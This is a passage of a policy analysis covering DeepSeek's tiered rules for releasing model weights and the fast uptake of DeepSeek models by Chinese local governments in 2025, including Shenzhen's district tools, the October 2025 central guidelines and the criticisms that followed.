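| DeepSeek's tier | Capability in an area of risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis of unacceptable risks, measures to reduce risk, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
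| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

The ethics committee has at least seven members, from teams including management, security, law and product development, and can invite outside experts. DeepSeek relies on their judgement and has set no fixed numerical limits.

Because the scale is relative, the stricter conditions will apply mostly to the most important models. Any new model that overtakes the best open-weight rival in cyberattack capability, for example, will be in L2 or L3 for that risk. In 2024 Liang said without qualification that DeepSeek would not change to closed source, but the company could now offer its strongest model only through its online service and still follow its own policy.

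DeepSeek would not be breaking the State Council's rules if its committee refused to release a model's weights. In the Opinions, the State Council asked for early assessment of AI risks and for "industry self-discipline". DeepSeek's new rules fit that request, although there is no sign that officials asked for them. Without the new weights, Chinese organisations that run DeepSeek on their own servers would have to stay with an older or weaker version.

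## How Chinese governments adopted DeepSeek and other domestic models

By early March 2025, 72 provincial and city governments in China had fully deployed DeepSeek, according to the Chinese technology think tank Zhiding. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025), an article for the American Jamestown Foundation, repeats the figure without explaining how Zhiding compiled it or what counts as full deployment. Mainland China has 31 provincial-level governments and more than 330 at the level below, so 72 would be about a fifth of the total. But the caption of the accompanying map refers to government departments, so Zhiding may have included cities where only one bureau had installed the model.

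Other counts use different units. China Services Info reported at least eight cities in mid-February. *DeepSeek在政务服务应用中的问题与对策*, by Li Bing, Ruan Xiaofeng and Wu Fang, counted over 100 "government units" and described that figure as incomplete. All three work for a research institute linked to the website of the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper.

Adoption spread fast, but "deployed" could mean very different things. Suzhou put R1 and V3 on a public computing platform, where users can adapt V3 to their own data. On 4 March, Beijing's city government launched an application that helps businesses with registration and forms. Guiyang, a provincial capital in the south-west, began with a chatbot, its public hotline and an emergency dispatch system.

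Many local governments were also using large language models before R1. *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age*, by the state think tank CAICT, lists more than 50 Chinese models that provincial and local governments had deployed. Suppliers won 81 public contracts involving such models in the first half of 2024, compared with one in the same period of 2023, according to Jiang (2024) in the South China Morning Post. The Chinese AI companies Zhipu and iFlytek were ahead at the time. Staff in the eastern city of Wuxi told Kankan News that they had built a similar document-writing assistant on other models before using DeepSeek.

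### Shenzhen

Shenzhen, a technology centre in southern China, is the best-documented case. In December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, the city proposed spending up to 50 million yuan (about US$7 million) a year to open public services and other fields to AI products. Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat (2025) reported this in a fact sheet for legislators who were about to visit.

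By 10 February, Shenzhen's Longgang district was running R1 on its government extranet, the network that departments share for unclassified work, according to Global Times' *Local govt departments in China deploy DeepSeek models to aid govt work* (2025). Longgang had already launched 34 AI applications on Chinese models since 2024. Shenzhen Daily's *DeepSeek-powered services accelerate smart governance* (2025) says that R1 supports more than 20,000 civil servants there. That appears to be the number who have access to it, and the article does not say how many use it.

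On 16 February, Shenzhen opened R1 to all its agencies through the government cloud, according to EyeShenzhen's *DeepSeek-R1 powers SZ's government services* (2025). Two days later, the city's Futian district introduced 70 "AI employees", software tools that run on R1, for 240 tasks in 11 categories. Futian tailored them to individual departments and connected them to stores of local documents. To prepare an administrative penalty, for example, an official uploads the record of the case discussion and the tool writes a draft within seconds, according to Sixth Tone's *As DeepSeek Expands, China’s Cities Roll Out ‘AI Public Servants’*. Other tools sort residents' requests or select companies that the district might persuade to invest.

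Each tool has a human "guardian", an official who oversees it and is accountable if something goes wrong. Gao Zeng, deputy head of Futian's digital services bureau, said the tools only assist civil servants and will not replace them. Nobody has reported how closely the guardians read the drafts.

The published results all come from Futian district itself, and news outlets report them inconsistently. *AI 'employees' help streamline city services* (Wang, 2025) reports the district spokeswoman as saying that a government circular now takes a few minutes instead of five days. Sixth Tone gives the five-day figure for customised documents, and Shenzhen Daily gives it for tailored administrative services, so it is unclear what used to take five days.

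The district's other figures cover narrow tasks. The accuracy rate of over 95% is for formatting, and a correctly formatted document can still cite the wrong law. The 90% saving is in document review time. *AI+政务* (2025), a brokerage report, gives a gain of at least 20% for the work as a whole. Accuracy in sorting residents' requests reportedly rose from 70% to 95%. This may be the most useful figure, because a wrongly sorted request is easy to recognise. None of the three news reports explains how Futian measured any of this.

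### Hotlines and decisions in other cities

Guangzhou, the provincial capital, upgraded its public hotline with DeepSeek "and other new technologies". The Guangzhou government says that the average wait fell by 43% and that the hotline now directs 97% of calls correctly, but it does not separate DeepSeek's contribution from the other technologies'. In Guiyang, a city official said DeepSeek could help save lives because the dispatch system can recommend first aid, but Thome reports no results.

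Some officials were also told to use AI in making decisions. The Party chief of Zhengzhou, a provincial capital in central China, urged senior officials to master models "such as DeepSeek" and use AI for decision-making, analysis and problem-solving. Foshan's Party newspaper wrote that DeepSeek could support government decisions. Cadres in Laibin received a similar instruction, although the quoted part mentions artificial intelligence without naming DeepSeek. The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI*, a reprint from the South China Morning Post, calls this the first time officials had been urged to use a specific model for decisions, but it does not describe any decision that an official made with the model's help.

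### Xiamen's list of proposed uses

In March 2025 the Xiamen City Data Administration (2025) published a list of 110 uses of AI that departments in the south-eastern port city wanted, 58 proposed by city departments and 52 by district departments. The list gives contact details for suppliers, so it shows what officials hoped to buy rather than what they were already using.

Many of the requests are for routine office work. The education bureau wanted software that fills in forms from its database, and the industry bureau wanted to automate the first check of companies' applications under its policies. The civil affairs bureau had more ambitious ideas, including virtual companions for elderly people and a system that would use sensors in their homes to predict disease. It also wanted to evaluate service staff by analysing their behaviour and call records.

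DeepSeek appears by name in only a few entries on the list. The police suggested it for transcribing emergency calls, locating incidents and filling in the forms. The transport bureau had chosen it for a chatbot to guide drivers through applying for a ride-hailing permit. CSET, which translated the list, considers most of the uses innocuous but points out several that involve surveillance or predictive policing, mostly proposed by districts. These include adding AI to automated drones and to "Sharp Eyes", a mass surveillance camera programme.

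Police use of DeepSeek was still mostly at the pilot stage in October 2025, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. The article also says police use it mainly for drafting documents and other basic tasks. That is plausible, but the source cited is a 2024 book, which is too early to cover the use of R1.

Shenzhen has continued to publish lists like Xiamen's. In the fifth, *“城市+AI”应用场景清单（第五批）*, officials asked for 50 government uses of AI. One would give legal advice to about 500,000 people involved in labour disputes. Another would search work-injury insurance claims for treatment unrelated to the injury.

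### What drove adoption

Thome found that, as of late March 2025, the central government had not announced whether it would adopt DeepSeek. The Government Work Report delivered to the legislature that month did not mention the company, so Thome goes too far in calling the session a signal to deploy DeepSeek across the country. Longgang had also installed R1 almost a month before Li Qiang delivered the report, and a week before Xi Jinping's symposium with entrepreneurs.

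Central bodies encouraged adoption indirectly, so an official who installed DeepSeek could assume that superiors would approve. AI+ had been national policy since March 2024, and that year several central departments had suggested using AI in "smart cities". By 6 February 2025, DeepSeek's models were available on the National Supercomputing Network, a platform the science ministry had launched. The Carnegie Endowment says that China's leaders responded to R1 by encouraging local governments to speed up the use of AI in critical infrastructure.

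Offices could adopt R1 quickly because its weights were free to download, without negotiating with its developer. But a supplier told China Daily that deployment could cost millions of yuan, which was too much for some local governments. Other suppliers offered "all-in-one machines", servers sold with a model already installed. Lenovo's started at 50,000 yuan, and the company had shipped more than a thousand, according to Huanqiu's *AI一体机市场“狂飙”,国产大模型落地引领市场新潮流*. The cheapest machines probably run one of the small distilled models, because the full R1 has 671 billion parameters.

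Competition also sped up adoption, as in Zhengzhou. On 15 February the city told leading officials in a lecture to adopt an AI mindset. Four days later Zhengzhou University installed the full-size R1, popularly called the "full-blooded" version, at its supercomputing centre. On 20 February officials in the city's high-tech zone used DeepSeek to help an entrepreneur register a company. The next day the zone installed the full model and became the first district in the city to run it for government work, according to Zhengzhou Evening News (2025).

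Shenzhen made similar claims to be first. In February, EyeShenzhen called it the first city in Guangdong province to offer R1 to all its agencies, and by April, Shenzhen Daily called it the first in the country to announce the use of DeepSeek in government services. Li Bing and colleagues noticed an attitude of "you adopt it, so I adopt it too" in some places.

Competition between cities probably best explains why so many acted within the same few weeks. The central government had already been enthusiastic about AI for almost a year, and free weights alone gave cities no reason to hurry. But free weights made the competition possible, because cities could use the model without first signing a contract with the developer.

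### The central rules that followed

In the AI+ Opinions of August 2025, the State Council sought to "accelerate" AI in many fields, but asked for progress in government affairs "in a safe, steady, and orderly fashion" (CSET's translation). It wants officials to identify what people need, plan services in advance and use AI throughout the paperwork.

The State Council wanted faster use of AI in bidding and tendering for public contracts, and it wanted the government's own purchasing to support the AI industry. The two passages on procurement don't name a supplier or give preference to open-source models.

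Detailed advice followed on 10 October 2025, when the CAC and the NDRC published the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) for government use. The agencies call the guidelines a "basic reference" and set no penalties. The guidelines list 13 uses, including answering the public's questions, drafting documents, inspecting infrastructure, helping law enforcement and warning of disasters. AI is to have a "supportive" role in all of them. The guidelines do not recommend any model or company.

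For common tasks such as drafting, departments should use only products that have been tested on the market and filed with the CAC. They may train specialised models for complex work, such as law enforcement. The agencies also suggest that companies build and run the systems and charge departments by use. That would favour cloud services over the on-site machines that offices had been buying.

The guideline's biggest change is to who may install a model. It lets provinces run models centrally for the governments below them, and tells cities to follow their province's requirements. Counties should "in principle" use the systems of the government above them and not build their own. City districts such as Longgang and Futian rank as counties. Longgang installed R1 before the city of Shenzhen offered it, a practice the agencies now discourage.

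Districts have still experimented under the rule. *政务智能体发展研究报告*, a December 2025 report by CAICT and Peking University, praises a Longgang platform on which civil servants can build their own AI agents. The guideline encourages trials of agents, and a district can presumably build them on a shared model.

### DeepSeek's share of government use

There appears to be no public count of the civilian government contracts that involved DeepSeek in 2025 or 2026, or any public comparison of its share with that of Alibaba's Qwen. Purchasing records would miss some use anyway, since an office that downloads a free model may pay only for a server. The Jamestown Foundation found dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools over six months, but they came from the military, whose purchasing platform publishes about 25,000 notices a day.

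The nearest substitute for data on government use is a survey of 700 companies by the research firm Frost & Sullivan. In the first half of 2025, Qwen accounted for 17.7% of their use of large models, ByteDance's Doubao 14.1% and DeepSeek 10.3%, according to China News Service (2025). In the second half, the shares rose to 32.1%, 21.3% and 18.4%, AIgazine reports. DeepSeek's share in government could well be higher, because 70% of the companies used public cloud services, while government offices had been installing DeepSeek on their own networks.

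Sales of all-in-one machines suggest that demand for local installation did not last. ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow* translates a report by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone on these machines, which local governments, state-owned companies and the military buy to run DeepSeek. The market had cooled significantly by later in 2025. Machines with the full model were selling poorly, and suppliers were competing for scattered orders of low- and mid-range machines, according to the summary in Finadium's *ChinAI*.

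### Objections and official replies

The most detailed Chinese criticism comes from Li Bing and colleagues. The table lists their main objections alongside the CAC and NDRC's later instructions in the October 2025 guideline.

| Problem | Criticism | Official instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | False answers could mislead the public and lead to bad decisions | Display warnings about the model's limits, and check answers by hand or with several models |
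| Data security | Sensitive government data could leak, or attackers could alter it | Keep secret and sensitive material out of unclassified models |
| Duplicated or idle systems | Some governments spent heavily without assessing what they needed | Share systems across departments and levels of government |
| Adoption for show | Some places copied others and exaggerated their results | Avoid "blind pursuit of technological leadership" and forced use |

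The critics have a commercial interest, because their institute's parent company sells a customer-service system that uses both DeepSeek and the company's own model. They say several ministries and provinces already use it. If so, DeepSeek may have reached central ministries through a supplier without any announcement, though the company does not specify which model each customer runs.

The agencies nevertheless accepted much of the criticism. They used the term "digital formalism" for technology that creates work or looks impressive without being useful. In one example from early 2025, the head of a data bureau in the Yangtze delta boasted at a press conference that its system could process as much data in a day as all the city's civil servants could in ten years. Kankan News reported that the remark caused controversy, partly because people worried about civil servants' jobs.

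Checking the output may also cancel the savings. Li Bing and colleagues mention an approval system in which AI greatly shortened some steps, but the office had to add staff to review the results, and total costs rose. They do not name the office or give figures. The example still matters because the guideline calls for this kind of review in services to the public, while cities usually announce savings for single steps.

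Apparently no one has independently evaluated accuracy, cost or time saved in any of these governments. The closest thing to an overall assessment is the December 2025 report by CAICT and Peking University, which covers AI agents but not simpler uses such as drafting. It found many scattered trials and little use at scale, and listed unreliable technology and poor fit with government systems among the obstacles. Several suppliers, including Alipay, helped with the report, and they had little reason to understate progress. Under the guideline, departments are to test models before launch and evaluate their performance afterwards, but they do not have to publish the results.
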